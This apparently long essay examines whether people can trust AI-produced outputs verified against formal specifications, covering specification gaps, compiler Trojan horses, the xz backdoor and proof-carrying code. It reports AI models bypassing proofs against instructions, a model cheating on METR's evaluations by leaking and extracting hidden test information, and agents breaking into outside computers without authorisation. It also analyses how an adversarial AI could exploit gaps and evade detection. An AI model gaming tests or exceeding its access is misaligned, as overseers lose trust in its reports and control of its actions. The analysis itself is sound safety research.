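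Juan Durán and Nico Formanek offer the reply better support. In "Grounds for Trust" (2018), they argue that people can be justified in trusting the results of computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to follow, if the process that produces those results is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. Their evidence of reliability includes tests of the program against its design and against the world, checks on whether its results hold up when the assumptions change slightly, the history of similar simulations, and expert judgement.

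People can gather this evidence without following the computation. But a new kind of output has little history, and deskilling would leave fewer experts to judge it. Even a long history can mislead if nobody compares the results with a known right answer, as happened with cluster inference in fMRI.

When a sound checker covers a property, somebody has to understand the checker, but nobody needs to understand the output. For other properties, somebody has to know enough about solutions of that kind to suspect what might be wrong. Otherwise people must wait for failures and learn from them, which may be acceptable for a sorting function but not for a bridge.

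### Calling the AI back

Shavit answers this in his MIT CSAIL essay, saying that the AI that created a program "can always be brought back to analyze or modify it". The AI would then do what Eline says a compiler's developers do, and people would have much less need to understand the code.

The OpenAI manuscripts show that "always" is too strong. The model is not public, and OpenAI has published summaries of its reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups of results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland, who says people should treat claims that a single agent solved the problems in one attempt as unverified until they can replicate the results with the model.

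Outsiders can ask a different model, but its answer may not settle whether a result is correct. The writer for Information Age asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, which described at least one of the prominent results as "a serious hallucination". ChatGPT may have been wrong, but a reader who can't follow the proof has only the two AI systems' conflicting claims to go on.

Modifying an output is often easier than explaining it. Thompson's algorithm adapted his circuit to a new part of the chip in 100 generations, which would have taken about seven hours at five seconds per test. Nobody had to understand the circuit, but Thompson had to think of moving it. Likewise, an AI system can repair faults that people report, but someone has to notice them first.

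If people ask an AI system to analyse its own work, the analysis is another new output. They can rely on it if it contains something they can check, such as a failing test or a formal proof. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said that its model spent about 88 hours on a problem involving the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, and that formalisation and verification took another 17 hours. If the analysis is only an explanation in words, people have to know enough about the subject to tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one, even when the AI system has no reason to mislead them.

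Shavit compares AI-written code to the story of farmers who weigh a pig by balancing it against rocks and then estimating what a rock weighs, and he does not claim certainty. In his view, people already accept colleagues' code based on a similar estimate of their skill. But that estimate usually comes from years of working with those colleagues and long experience of the mistakes people make. People have much less evidence when a new AI system works on a problem nobody has solved.

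## What happens when outputs are optimized against the specification?

Suppose the hospital's programmer writes the "sorted" clause but forgets the "permutation" clause, which requires the output to contain exactly the patients in the input. An empty list now passes, because it has no patients out of order. If she hands this specification to a colleague, the omission probably does no harm, because the colleague knows what a patient list is for and will write an ordinary sort, which also meets the missing clause.

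She might instead give the specification to an AI system that looks for the fastest function that passes. Any method that sorts 100 patients by comparing them in pairs needs at least 525 comparisons in the worst case, while returning an empty list needs none. The function that drops every patient from the list is therefore the best possible answer to her specification, and a good enough search will find it.

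The colleague had no reason to exploit the gap in the specification, but the search gets a better score by doing so. It will also tend to drop any unwritten requirement that lowers the score. If the specification for a steel joint mentions only loads, a search for the lightest joint will remove the extra steel that engineers have always added to allow for rust.

### Why the winner's score is too high

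Engineers often can't measure what they want directly, so they score designs with a simulation or test that is sometimes wrong. Suppose an engineer scores several equally good designs, and the errors in the scores average zero. A design picked at random would have a score that is right on average, but the highest-scoring design is the one with the largest error in its favor, so its score tends to be too high.

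| Designs scored | Average error in the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ too high |
| 100 | 2.5σ too high |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ too high |

The simulation in this example has no bias. The winner's score is too high only because the engineer used the scores to choose the winner.

A short argument limits how large this effect can get. Let M be the largest of the n errors E₁, …, Eₙ, and let t be any positive number. Then exp(tM) is one of the terms exp(tE₁), …, exp(tEₙ), so it can't exceed their sum. For normal errors, each term averages exp(t²σ²/2). Because the exponential function curves upward, exp(t × the average of M) can't exceed the average of exp(tM). Together these facts give

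exp(t × average of M) ≤ n · exp(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms and setting t = √(2 ln n)/σ gives

average of M ≤ σ√(2 ln n).

If the errors are normally distributed, the bound rises from 3.7σ for 1,000 designs to 5.3σ for a million, so a much wider search makes the problem only slightly worse.

Searching also finds better designs when the designs differ in true quality. If that quality varies as much as the errors do, the highest-scoring of 100 designs scores about 3.5σ above the average, and half of that lead is real. The engineer gains by searching, but she shouldn't treat the top design's score as a safety margin.

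Unlike normal errors, many mistakes in specifications are rare and large. Suppose one design in a thousand exploits a fault in the scoring and outscores every ordinary design. An engineer who chooses designs for other reasons will meet that fault about once in a thousand projects. A search through 1,000 independent designs has a 63% chance of including at least one such design, and a search through 10,000 has a 99.995% chance. A search that includes one will select it. By the rule of three, testing 3,000 ordinary designs without finding a problem would put the rate of such faults below about one in 1,000, but a search through 10,000 could still be likely to include one.

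Many searches change a design in small steps and keep each change that raises the score, so they can move towards a fault that random sampling would almost never find.

### Safety checks that compilers delete

Compilers already use gaps in the specification this way. An optimising compiler looks for faster code that still meets its contract, but that contract, semantic preservation, guarantees nothing about a program that does something C leaves undefined. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) examines how this affects safety checks.

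Suppose a program copies a message into a block of memory that starts at the address buf. The sender states the message's length, len, and the program refuses the message if buf + len reaches the end of the block. A huge len can defeat this test because an address that grows too large may wrap round to a small number, like a car's mileage counter returning to zero. The programmer therefore adds a second test, which refuses the message if buf + len is less than buf.

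The C standard leaves overflow in an address calculation undefined, so a compiler may assume it never happens. Then buf + len is never less than buf, the second test never rejects anything, and gcc deletes it. The program runs slightly faster and handles ordinary messages correctly, but an attacker can now write past the end of the block. Wang and colleagues found similar tests in the Chromium browser, the Linux kernel and the Python interpreter.

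They built a tool called Stack, which looks for code that a compiler may remove or simplify only by assuming that undefined behaviour never occurs. Developers confirmed and fixed 160 bugs that it found. Stack also flagged such code in 3,471 (about 40%) of the 8,575 packages containing C or C++ in Debian, a version of Linux. A flagged package isn't necessarily open to attack, because some of the flagged code was redundant anyway and no compiler yet removed some of the rest.

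The danger grew as compilers improved. Wang and colleagues tried six sample checks on several versions of gcc. The 2001 version deleted one check and the 2013 version deleted five. Recompiling a program with a newer compiler could therefore make it unsafe after a decade of safe use, even if nobody had changed its code. So a program's safety under a weak optimiser is poor evidence that it will be safe under a stronger one.

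The C standard allows these deletions, so programmers mostly had to repair their own code. In the example, they can avoid the overflow by comparing len with the space left in the block. Sometimes specialists changed the rules instead. One piece of Linux code used a pointer before testing whether it was null (pointed to nothing). Using a null pointer is undefined, so gcc removed the test, which turned a minor mistake into a way for attackers to gain control of the system. Linux's developers now compile the kernel with an option that makes gcc keep such tests.

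Changing the rules can undo some of the optimiser's speed gains. One proposal for C++ would give local variables an initial value, so that reading one before the program assigns it a value is no longer undefined. According to *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization*, reported slowdowns range from 4% in the Linux kernel to 13% in a set of benchmarks.

### Checkerboards in structural design

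In structural design, the optimiser's output was visible to anyone, but specialists at first took it for a discovery. *Topology optimization* divides a region into small squares and decides which to fill with material, often to make the structure as stiff as possible for a given amount of material. It calculates stiffness with the finite element method, which the designers of Sleipner A also used. Many of the results contained patches of alternating solid and empty squares. Sigmund and Petersson (1998) recall in their survey of such problems, *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, that people once believed these checkerboards were some sort of optimal microstructure. The guess was reasonable because, in theory, very fine patterns of material and holes can be stiffer than any design with large holes.

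Papers from 1995 and 1996 showed that the checkerboards came from a fault in the model. The solid squares in a checkerboard touch only at their corners, where real material would bend or break easily. Simple finite elements calculate how a whole square deforms from the movement of its four corners, and can't represent sharp bending near a corner. Checkerboards therefore appeared much stiffer in the model than they would be in reality, so the optimiser put material into them.

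The specification caused another problem in topology optimization. Adding holes to a design without changing the amount of material generally makes it stiffer, so a finer pattern is nearly always better, and in general no best design exists. Sigmund and Petersson show the same beam optimized with 600 elements and with 5,400, and the second design is far more intricate. Engineers need a part that somebody can manufacture, but the specification covered only stiffness and material. One repair is to limit the total length of the design's edges, including those of the holes.

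Engineers can mostly prevent checkerboards by using elements with eight or nine points instead of four, though these take more computing time. However, these elements can fail when combined with another common repair. Many programs allow squares of intermediate density during the search, and discourage them by making stiffness proportional to the density raised to a power p. If p = 3, a square of half density uses half the material but provides only an eighth of the stiffness. In one example that Sigmund and Petersson cite, the better elements prevented checkerboards only if p was below 2.29, so an engineer who raised p to get rid of half-dense material could bring the checkerboards back.

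Some users smooth the final picture. Sigmund and Petersson say this ignores the underlying problem and advise against it, but many commercial programs did it automatically. Someone using such a program might never see the checkerboard and so might not realize there was a problem.

### Who can repair the model?

*Operations research* uses mathematical models to plan things like delivery routes and staff rotas, and its analysts expect to find gaps this way. They write down the constraints, run the solver, look for faults in its plan, add a constraint and run it again. George Dantzig, who invented the simplex method for solving linear programs, described doing this with his own diet in "The Diet Problem" (1990). He wanted to lose weight without going hungry, so his program maximised the weight of his food, not counting water, subject to limits on calories and nutrients.

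The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements had no limit on salt, and the doctor said most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig then limited bouillon to three cubes a day, and the next solution contained two pounds of bran.

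Nobody had written down a salt limit because ordinary eaters didn't need one. Dantzig needed no special training to find this gap, since anyone can see that 200 bouillon cubes is too many, and a deskilled specification writer could probably find it too. The nurse's schedule of 11 patients is more plausible, so only someone who knew about the half-hour walk between the clinics would think to reduce her four hours to three and a half. With that change, the solver returns 10 patients.

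The checkerboards required much more of an engineer, who had to suspect a result that looked like a clever microstructure, trace it to the way simple elements deform, and choose a repair that dealt with the cause. Sigmund and Petersson date the method to 1988, so specialists took about seven years to explain the fault. A writer who had only ever specified loads and volumes would have had little chance of doing the same.

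Even skilled people can fix one case of a mistake without fixing its cause. Postgres, a widely used database, stores whole numbers from −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1. Dividing −2⁶³ by −1 should give 2⁶³, which is one more than the maximum, and C leaves the result undefined. The Postgres developers checked for this overflow only after the division, by which time many processors would already have stopped the program. Anyone allowed to send the database a query could therefore crash it. The developers had tried this division in 2006 and concluded that it "seemed OK". Wang and colleagues believe the developers tested it on an older type of processor, where the division didn't cause a crash.

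Wang and colleagues sent a patch that checked for the two dangerous numbers before dividing. The Postgres developers insisted on their own version, which detects −2⁶³ by negating it and checking whether the sign has changed. But negating −2⁶³ also overflows, so a compiler may delete that test as well, though none that Wang and colleagues examined did so at the time. The Postgres developers were experienced programmers who had just had the fault explained to them. A deskilled writer could report that the database had crashed, but would probably have to ask the producer for both the diagnosis and the new clause.

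### Weak specifications in tests of AI systems

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), the source of the success rates that Tegmark reported, provides some evidence of how often AI-written programs meet a specification that isn't the intended one. On most tasks, each AI model had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure, so it was briefly searching for a program the checker would accept.

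Bursuc and colleagues then inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and each source of problems. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. So in roughly a quarter of these successes, the program met a specification that didn't match its writers' intent. When Dafny specifications were weak, the models gave trivial solutions, and Bursuc and colleagues consider this correct behaviour. The sample was small, and AI models had done the translating, so these figures aren't an estimate of how often a careful human writer leaves a gap.

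*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines one of the weak specifications. The task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which is the largest number of items one can pick from a list, in order, so that each is larger than the last. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the answer is 3, and one such subsequence is 3, 4, 5. The Dafny and Verus versions in the vericoding benchmark required only that the result be between zero and the length of the list. A program that always returns 0 passes, and the placeholder code in the Dafny task already did that.

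Zhao and colleagues wrote stricter specifications for 77 textbook algorithms. For the longest increasing subsequence problem, some increasing subsequence must have the returned length and none may be longer. Formal-methods experts wrote and reviewed the specifications by hand, partly because the tests used to validate another benchmark's specifications had missed errors. Zhao and colleagues cite the company Harmonic, which found mistakes in 10% of that benchmark's specifications.

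After a program passed the formal checker, Zhao and colleagues had a language model judge whether it implemented the algorithm in the task description. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Model | Language | Passed the checker | Also passed the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Dafny | 38 of 77 | 33 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Verus | 11 of 77 | 9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Lean | 18 of 77 | 9 |
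| Gemini-3 Flash | Dafny | 43 of 77 | 31 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | Verus | 20 of 77 | 19 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | Lean | 7 of 77 | 6 |

Of these 137 machine-verified programs, 30 failed the judge. The failures included two different problems. Some programs bypassed the proof, for example by telling the checker to assume a contradiction, from which anything follows, although the instructions had forbidden this. A checker that accepts such a program isn't sound, and its developers can fix that by rejecting the commands involved, as Bursuc and colleagues did.

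Other programs had valid proofs but used a simpler algorithm than the description asked for. For example, if the description calls for merge sort, bubble sort still satisfies the two sorting clauses but is much slower on long lists. The required algorithm appeared only in the English description, not in the formal specification, so no formal checker could enforce it. These programs might be adequate for someone who doesn't care about speed. Zhao and colleagues don't say how many failures were in each group, and the judge may have made mistakes.

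### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, met a larger version of this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

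METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

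| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts at the same tasks. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. To judge what the model could do, METR relied partly on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of others.

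METR also says that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. Even the lowest estimate depends on METR having caught the cheating, since an undetected exploit would count as a success.

### Do specifications improve with each exploit?

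Every exploit someone notices can become a new clause, so specifications should improve with use. This reply is good where people can reliably find the exploits. When Wang and colleagues ran Stack on Kerberos, a system for checking users' identities, it reported 11 bugs. The developers fixed all 11, and Stack then reported none.

How much each repair helps depends on how general it is. Suppose the engineer with 1,000 equally good designs finds the error in the top design's score, rejects that design, and repeats this with the next one. After nine rejections, the tenth design's score is still about 2.3σ too high on average, compared with 3.2σ for the first. She does much better if she finds a cause that the nine errors share and corrects the simulation. That requires understanding why the designs scored well, which is difficult if nobody comprehends the designs.

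Somebody must also notice the exploit, and many exploits are much less obvious than 500 gallons of vinegar. Wang and colleagues found that programmers rarely notice when a compiler deletes a safety check, because the program behaves normally until someone attacks it. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so visible, and says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer, since those models might have learned to evade detection.

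This can happen without deliberate concealment. If people reject the outputs in which they notice a fault and keep the rest, the remaining faults will be those that people tend to miss. The hospital's programmer would discover an empty patient list on the first night, but a function that shuffles equally urgent patients could stay in use for years.

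## What if the system producing the outputs is working against its users?

The two sorting clauses don't specify the order of tied patients, so an AI system looking for the fastest function will use whichever order takes the least computation. A system working to make patients from one part of town wait as long as possible could return a function that puts them last among the ties every night. That function satisfies both clauses and can run just as fast as one without this bias. The nurses may not notice, because some patient has to come last in any tie.

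An *optimizer* chooses the highest-scoring output that the checker accepts, however harmful it is, so it exploits a gap in the specification only if doing so raises its score. An *adversary* has aims that conflict with its users'. It chooses the most harmful output that the checker accepts and that scores well enough to satisfy its users, so it can exploit gaps that leave every measured result as good as before.

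People can look for an optimizer's exploits by asking which shortcuts would raise the score. They would soon find the empty patient list this way, but not the function that discriminates by address, because discriminating doesn't make the function faster.

Two disclosures from the summer of 2026 are reasons to take this possibility seriously. Anthropic and OpenAI each reported that, during security evaluations, their agents had broken into other organisations' computers without either company's authorisation. The disclosures show that a capable system may not keep to the task its developers gave it. They don't show that an agent was working against its users, since an agent trying to get a better test result might also break in.

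A domain-restricted AI with no model of people would struggle to predict which faults its users will overlook. If the restriction works, specification writers face only an optimizer. If nobody can confirm that it works, they need safeguards that don't depend on it.

### Ken Thompson's compiler

People normally trust compilers and solvers on the assumption that their faults are accidental. Accidental faults often affect many ordinary inputs, so random testing has a fair chance of finding them. Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a fault that he had planted in a compiler on purpose. (He helped create the Unix operating system, and is not the Thompson who evolved the circuit.)

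Thompson's altered compiler recognised the Unix program that checks passwords at login. Whenever it translated that program, it added code that accepted one extra password, which Thompson knew. He called this a *Trojan horse* rather than a bug because it was deliberate.

Suppose the extra password is eight lower-case letters, which allows about 209 billion possibilities. A tester who tries a million of them at random has about one chance in 209,000 of finding it. By the rule of three, a million correct refusals put the failure rate for random passwords below about 3 in a million. That bound is correct, but it does not protect against someone who already knows the password.

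Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen the addition. To hide it, Thompson relied on the C compiler being written in C, which means that an existing compiler has to translate each new version. He explained the idea with a harmless example. C programmers write \v for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. Somebody has to put the number 11 into the compiler's source once and compile it. The resulting compiler understands \v, so the next version of the source can use \v instead of the number. The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but each new compiler inherits it from the compiler that translated it.

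Thompson's second Trojan horse worked the same way. When the altered compiler translated the compiler's own source, it put both Trojan horses into the result, so he could delete them from the source. Anyone who then compiled the clean source with the altered compiler would get another altered compiler, with no trace of the changes in its source.

Ken Thompson concluded that nobody can trust code they did not entirely create themselves. A sound translation validator would reject his login program, because it does something its source does not permit. But a compromised compiler could also alter the validator when compiling it. Attackers have since used part of Thompson's idea. In 2009, researchers discovered a virus that altered copies of the Delphi compiler so that every program compiled with an infected copy contained the virus.

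### Compiling a compiler twice

Wheeler's defence uses a second compiler to check the first. David A. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proves that this method can show whether a compiler matches its source code. Let A be the suspect compiler, in the binary form that the computer runs, and let s be its supposed source code. In the simplest case, A should reproduce itself exactly when it compiles s. The test then has five steps:

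1. Compile s with A and confirm that the result is identical to A. A corrupted compiler can pass this step, but a failure shows that the testers don't control everything that affects the result.
2. Choose an unrelated compiler T that can also compile s.
3. Compile s with T, and call the result X. X and A will contain different machine code, but if A is honest they do the same job, because both come from s.
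4. Compile s with X, and call the result Y.
5. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

Let c(s, T) be the result of compiling s with T. Then Y = c(s, c(s, T)). X behaves as s describes, and so does A if it hasn't been tampered with. Both should therefore produce the same output when they compile s, so Y should equal A. If A contains a Trojan horse that isn't in s, X won't contain it, because T didn't insert it. Y won't contain it either, so Y will differ from A.

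This reasoning assumes that T translates s correctly and that the compiler s describes is deterministic, since otherwise an uncorrupted A might differ from Y. It also assumes that T, the computer and the program that compares the files have no hidden changes that affect this test, though T may be slow or even contain other malicious code. Wheeler points out that an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler used in the test, and that defenders can choose those compilers after the attack. He demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

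Passing the test shows only that A matches s, so somebody still has to read s. Wheeler cites a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that was found in 2016 to be quietly adding data-collection calls to the programs it compiled. His test would not normally detect such behaviour.

This limits how far the defence extends to AI outputs. Wheeler turns a problem about unreadable machine code into one about source code, which programmers read every day. If an AI system produces a program that nobody can comprehend, people have only the specification to read. They could have a second AI system write a program from the same specification, but two programs without sabotage can both satisfy it and still differ in almost everything else, so a mismatch wouldn't show that either had been sabotaged.

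*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends Thompson's concern to projects in which one AI agent writes the requirements, another designs the program, and others write, review and test the code. A developer who approves the final code may be relying on an assumption that an earlier agent made and nobody examined. The paper offers a framework for describing this reliance but doesn't test it.

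### The xz backdoor

In 2024 an attack reached a software layer that many people rely on without knowing it. On 29 March, Freund (2024) warned other developers in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that two versions of xz, a data compression package, contained a *backdoor*, or hidden way in. It affected the server for ssh, which people use to log in to distant computers. The ssh server doesn't use xz directly, but several versions of Linux had connected it to another library that did, so an administrator could depend on xz without having chosen it.

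Part of the backdoor was in the packaged release but not in the project's public source repository, so people who read only the repository couldn't have seen that part. Freund thought the person who submitted the changes was probably involved, not someone whose computer had been hacked.

Freund found the backdoor because logins were using too much processor time and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. In his example, a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the backdoor and 0.299 seconds without it. He says he is not a security researcher, but he investigated until he found the cause. Few Linux distributions had adopted the affected versions, and most of those that had were pre-release editions.

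CompCert's contract and the two sorting clauses omit running time, among other properties. In this case, someone noticed a half-second delay and thought it was worth explaining. A more careful attacker might not have left that clue, so the discovery is weak evidence of how many other backdoors people have missed.

### Why a sound checker can ignore motives

Thompson's login program and the altered xz both relied on users running code that nobody had checked against a statement of what it must never do. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A sound checker for that property would reject Thompson's program no matter who submitted it. It would also reject the xz backdoor if the check covered every library that the ssh server loads. The abstraction-layer reply's best answer to the worry about a malicious producer is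 that the producer's motives don't matter for any property the specification covers.

George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in 1997 for users who want to run code from a source they don't trust. Suppose the hospital lets outside companies run small programs on its records computer, but the programs may read only entries 0 to 99 of one table.

1. The hospital publishes this rule.
2. A company sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the rule.
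3. The hospital's own software reads the program and derives a formula that, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the rule.
4. A checker confirms that the company's proof really proves that formula.

If the program tests that i is at least 0 and less than 100 before it reads entry i, the formula is

(0 ≤ i and i < 100) ⇒ (0 ≤ i and i < 100),

which is easy to prove. If the company left out the first test, the formula is

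i < 100 ⇒ (0 ≤ i and i < 100).

This formula is false when i = −1, so it has no valid proof, and a sound checker will reject any proof the company sends. Since the hospital derives the formula from the program it is about to run, the company can't substitute a valid proof about some other program. If somebody alters the program on its way to the hospital and the proof still passes, the altered program also obeys the rule.

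Tegmark and Omohundro would apply this well beyond memory access. They want hardware that won't run code without a proof, and DNA synthesis machines and drones that won't operate without one. They argue that only proof deserves complete trust, because an adversary can easily manufacture other kinds of evidence. They are right that a clean record is much weaker evidence if the system that produced it had a reason to keep it clean.

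They also argue that any safety property without a proof must be open to attack, because Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof for any statement that is true in every situation consistent with the axioms. If a property has no proof, some situation fits the axioms and violates the property. If the axioms describe a computer down to the last bit, the computer can get into that situation. But if they describe a bridge only roughly, the real bridge may never be able to get into it.

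### Harms outside the specification

A program can be proven to reject logins without a password and still send patients' names to a stranger. In an online debate about Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, a commenter who favoured proof-carrying code raised a broader version of this problem. The commenter said a program could carry a proof that attackers can't make it misbehave, but it is much harder to prove that the program won't damage anything else. An ordinary series of requests might trigger an unknown fault in someone else's database server. To rule that out, the specification writer would have to describe every way the rest of the world could come to harm.

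Sometimes a specification writer can leave the producer almost no choices. If the hospital adds that tied patients must stay in order of arrival, each input has only one correct output. An honest function and a malicious one must then return the same list, so the malicious one can do harm only in other ways, such as running slowly or sending data elsewhere. The hospital can restrict those too, but only if someone thinks of them. By contrast, a specification of a bridge joint's loads, dimensions and weight still allows many designs.

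### Dickson and Omohundro on the physical world

A proof also applies only to a formal model, which may not match the real object. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, the post that started the debate, Dickson (2024) argues that formal verification works on symbols and fully specified rules, but the physical world has no complete set of such rules.

One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that certain faults in the lander's software would not make it fail. They didn't prove that it would land safely, or that a transistor wouldn't break. Dickson says that about half of all Mars missions have failed and cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, so perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

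Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine described in a proof is the machine in front of them. Someone would have to confirm that its wiring matches the design and that it has no manufacturing defects or secret additions. A person using a chatbot over the internet can't even inspect the machine. He concludes that guarantees about physical systems would need intensive, continuous inspection.

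Modelling is hardest in biology. Dickson argues that to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people, researchers would have to simulate the roughly 36 trillion cells of a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the required biological knowledge to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

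One reader objected that Dickson had made the proposal sound more ambitious than it was. Tegmark and Omohundro's supporters could ask for a machine that provably can't make certain named pathogens, and the proof wouldn't require simulating bodies. This is fair, but the proof would cover only the pathogens on the list, and people would still have to decide which ones to include.

Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers don't have to verify every possible system. They can design systems so that their safety is provable. He added that simulation is not the only way to prove something about a physical system, and gave the example of a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, position x, velocity v and acceleration a, and the spring has stiffness k, then ma = −kx. The total energy is

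E = ½mv² + ½kx².

The energy's rate of change is mva + kxv = v(ma + kx), which is zero, so the energy stays constant. Since ½kx² can never exceed E, the weight cannot move further from the centre than √(2E/k). This limit holds for all time, although nobody has calculated where the weight will be at any particular moment.

But the limit depends on the equation. If somebody pushes the weight, its energy can rise and it may move beyond the limit. Engineers usually add a safety margin to allow for such differences between model and reality. A margin works well if the differences are accidental, but an adversary that builds the device can look for a design that behaves very differently from the model.

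Omohundro also argued that physicists know the basic laws behind everyday events, so formal models have firm foundations. Another commenter answered that nobody can use those laws to calculate what most everyday materials will do. Engineers instead use different approximations for friction, fluids and semiconductors, and rely on experiments to find out which ones work.

When a reader asked whether he expected to prove that an advanced AI would behave safely, Omohundro said his aim was to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI. That would take software without security holes, codes that nobody can break mathematically and hardware that doesn't leak signals. The infrastructure would carry out an AI system's request only if the system proved that the request obeyed the rules. He accepted that an AI hiding outside this infrastructure could be a huge problem, and that the transition to verified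 systems could cause great hardship.

The two men disagree less about this narrower aim. Dickson also thinks verified code would be worthwhile in power plants and water treatment. Omohundro's case is strong for software and for devices simple enough to model well. For a new bridge joint or a new molecule, Dickson's doubts seem more justified, because the harm may come from something the model leaves out.

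### Faults in the checker

A correct model and a complete specification don't protect users if the checker accepts false proofs. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one in a billion of the faulty proofs that honest producers submit. This would hardly ever matter in ordinary use, but a malicious producer would look for those proofs. For example, drat-trim's misreading of −010 as −8 probably did little harm in practice because solvers have no reason to write numbers that way, but an adversary might do so to exploit the error.

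Proving the checker correct helps, and Cruz-Filipe and colleagues did this for a checker of solvers' proof logs. However, the checker still runs on a computer, and another program translated it into machine code. Ken Thompson said he could have put his Trojan horse in an assembler or in a processor's internal instructions, where it would be even harder to find.

Wheeler thinks his test could work for hardware in principle, but comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files. He mentions a sabotaged processor that University of Michigan researchers demonstrated in 2016, with a flaw that a single employee at a chip factory could plant. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that their scheme depends on the hardware that checks the proofs, and they list tamper detection among the problems that still need work.

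A small group of specialists can build and inspect one checker that serves many specification writers. Those writers don't need to know how to build it, so the checker is no less sound if they lose skill.

### More gaps to choose from

Deskilling is more dangerous when it causes writers to leave harmful properties out of the specification. Suppose a design could have any of 20 harmful properties that don't affect its score, with harms of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. The specification writer rules out most of them but forgets k at random. If the design has one of the forgotten properties by accident, the average harm is 10.5. A strategic producer will choose the worst forgotten property, whose average harm is 21k/(k + 1).

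| Properties the writer forgot | Average harm if one occurs by accident | Average harm if the producer chooses the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 19.1 |

A weak writer does worse against either kind of producer, because forgetting more properties also makes accidents more likely. But only the strategic producer can use a longer list of omissions to cause a worse harm each time. The difference between strong and weak writers is probably larger in practice than in this example, because a skilled writer would tend to rule out the worst harms first. Even a skilled writer isn't safe, though, because a determined adversary needs only one harmful property that she forgot to rule out.

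An adversarial system can also deprive specification writers of the feedback they learn from, because it has reason to avoid faults that its users would notice. A writer could work with it for years without seeing anything go wrong, and she and the hospital would probably take that as a sign that her specifications were good.

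## Can a specification be checked by people who could not do the work it describes?

A specification writer who learns little from finished work can still examine the specification before anyone uses it. This suggests repairing the abstraction-layer reply by giving specification writers their own equivalents of programmers' debuggers, testing tools and shared libraries. These might make up for some of the skill the writers lose.

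### Why no checker can confirm intent

A checker compares two things that somebody has stated exactly. The hospital's programmer can use one to compare a function with the two sorting clauses, but not to compare the clauses with what the hospital wants, because nobody has stated that exactly. An exact statement of what the hospital wants would be another specification, perhaps with a clause about ties, and she would have to ask whether that one was right.

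Tools for examining specifications compare them with a substitute for what the writer intended, such as a list of examples, a program, a second specification or a reader's reaction. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, and the point of disagreement shows where to look. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both may contain the same mistake.

### Mistakes by experts

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three distributed systems that experts had proved correct with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers, which have to stay consistent when one of them crashes or the network loses a message. They read and tested the code for more than eight months and found 16 bugs.

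| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | One specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept incorrect programs |
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

If the network delivers a client's request to add 1 to a counter twice, a server that adds 2 could still meet the specification in the table's first row. Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about what surrounded the proved part. Chapar, one of the three systems, used algorithms that assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could replace a newer value with an older one.

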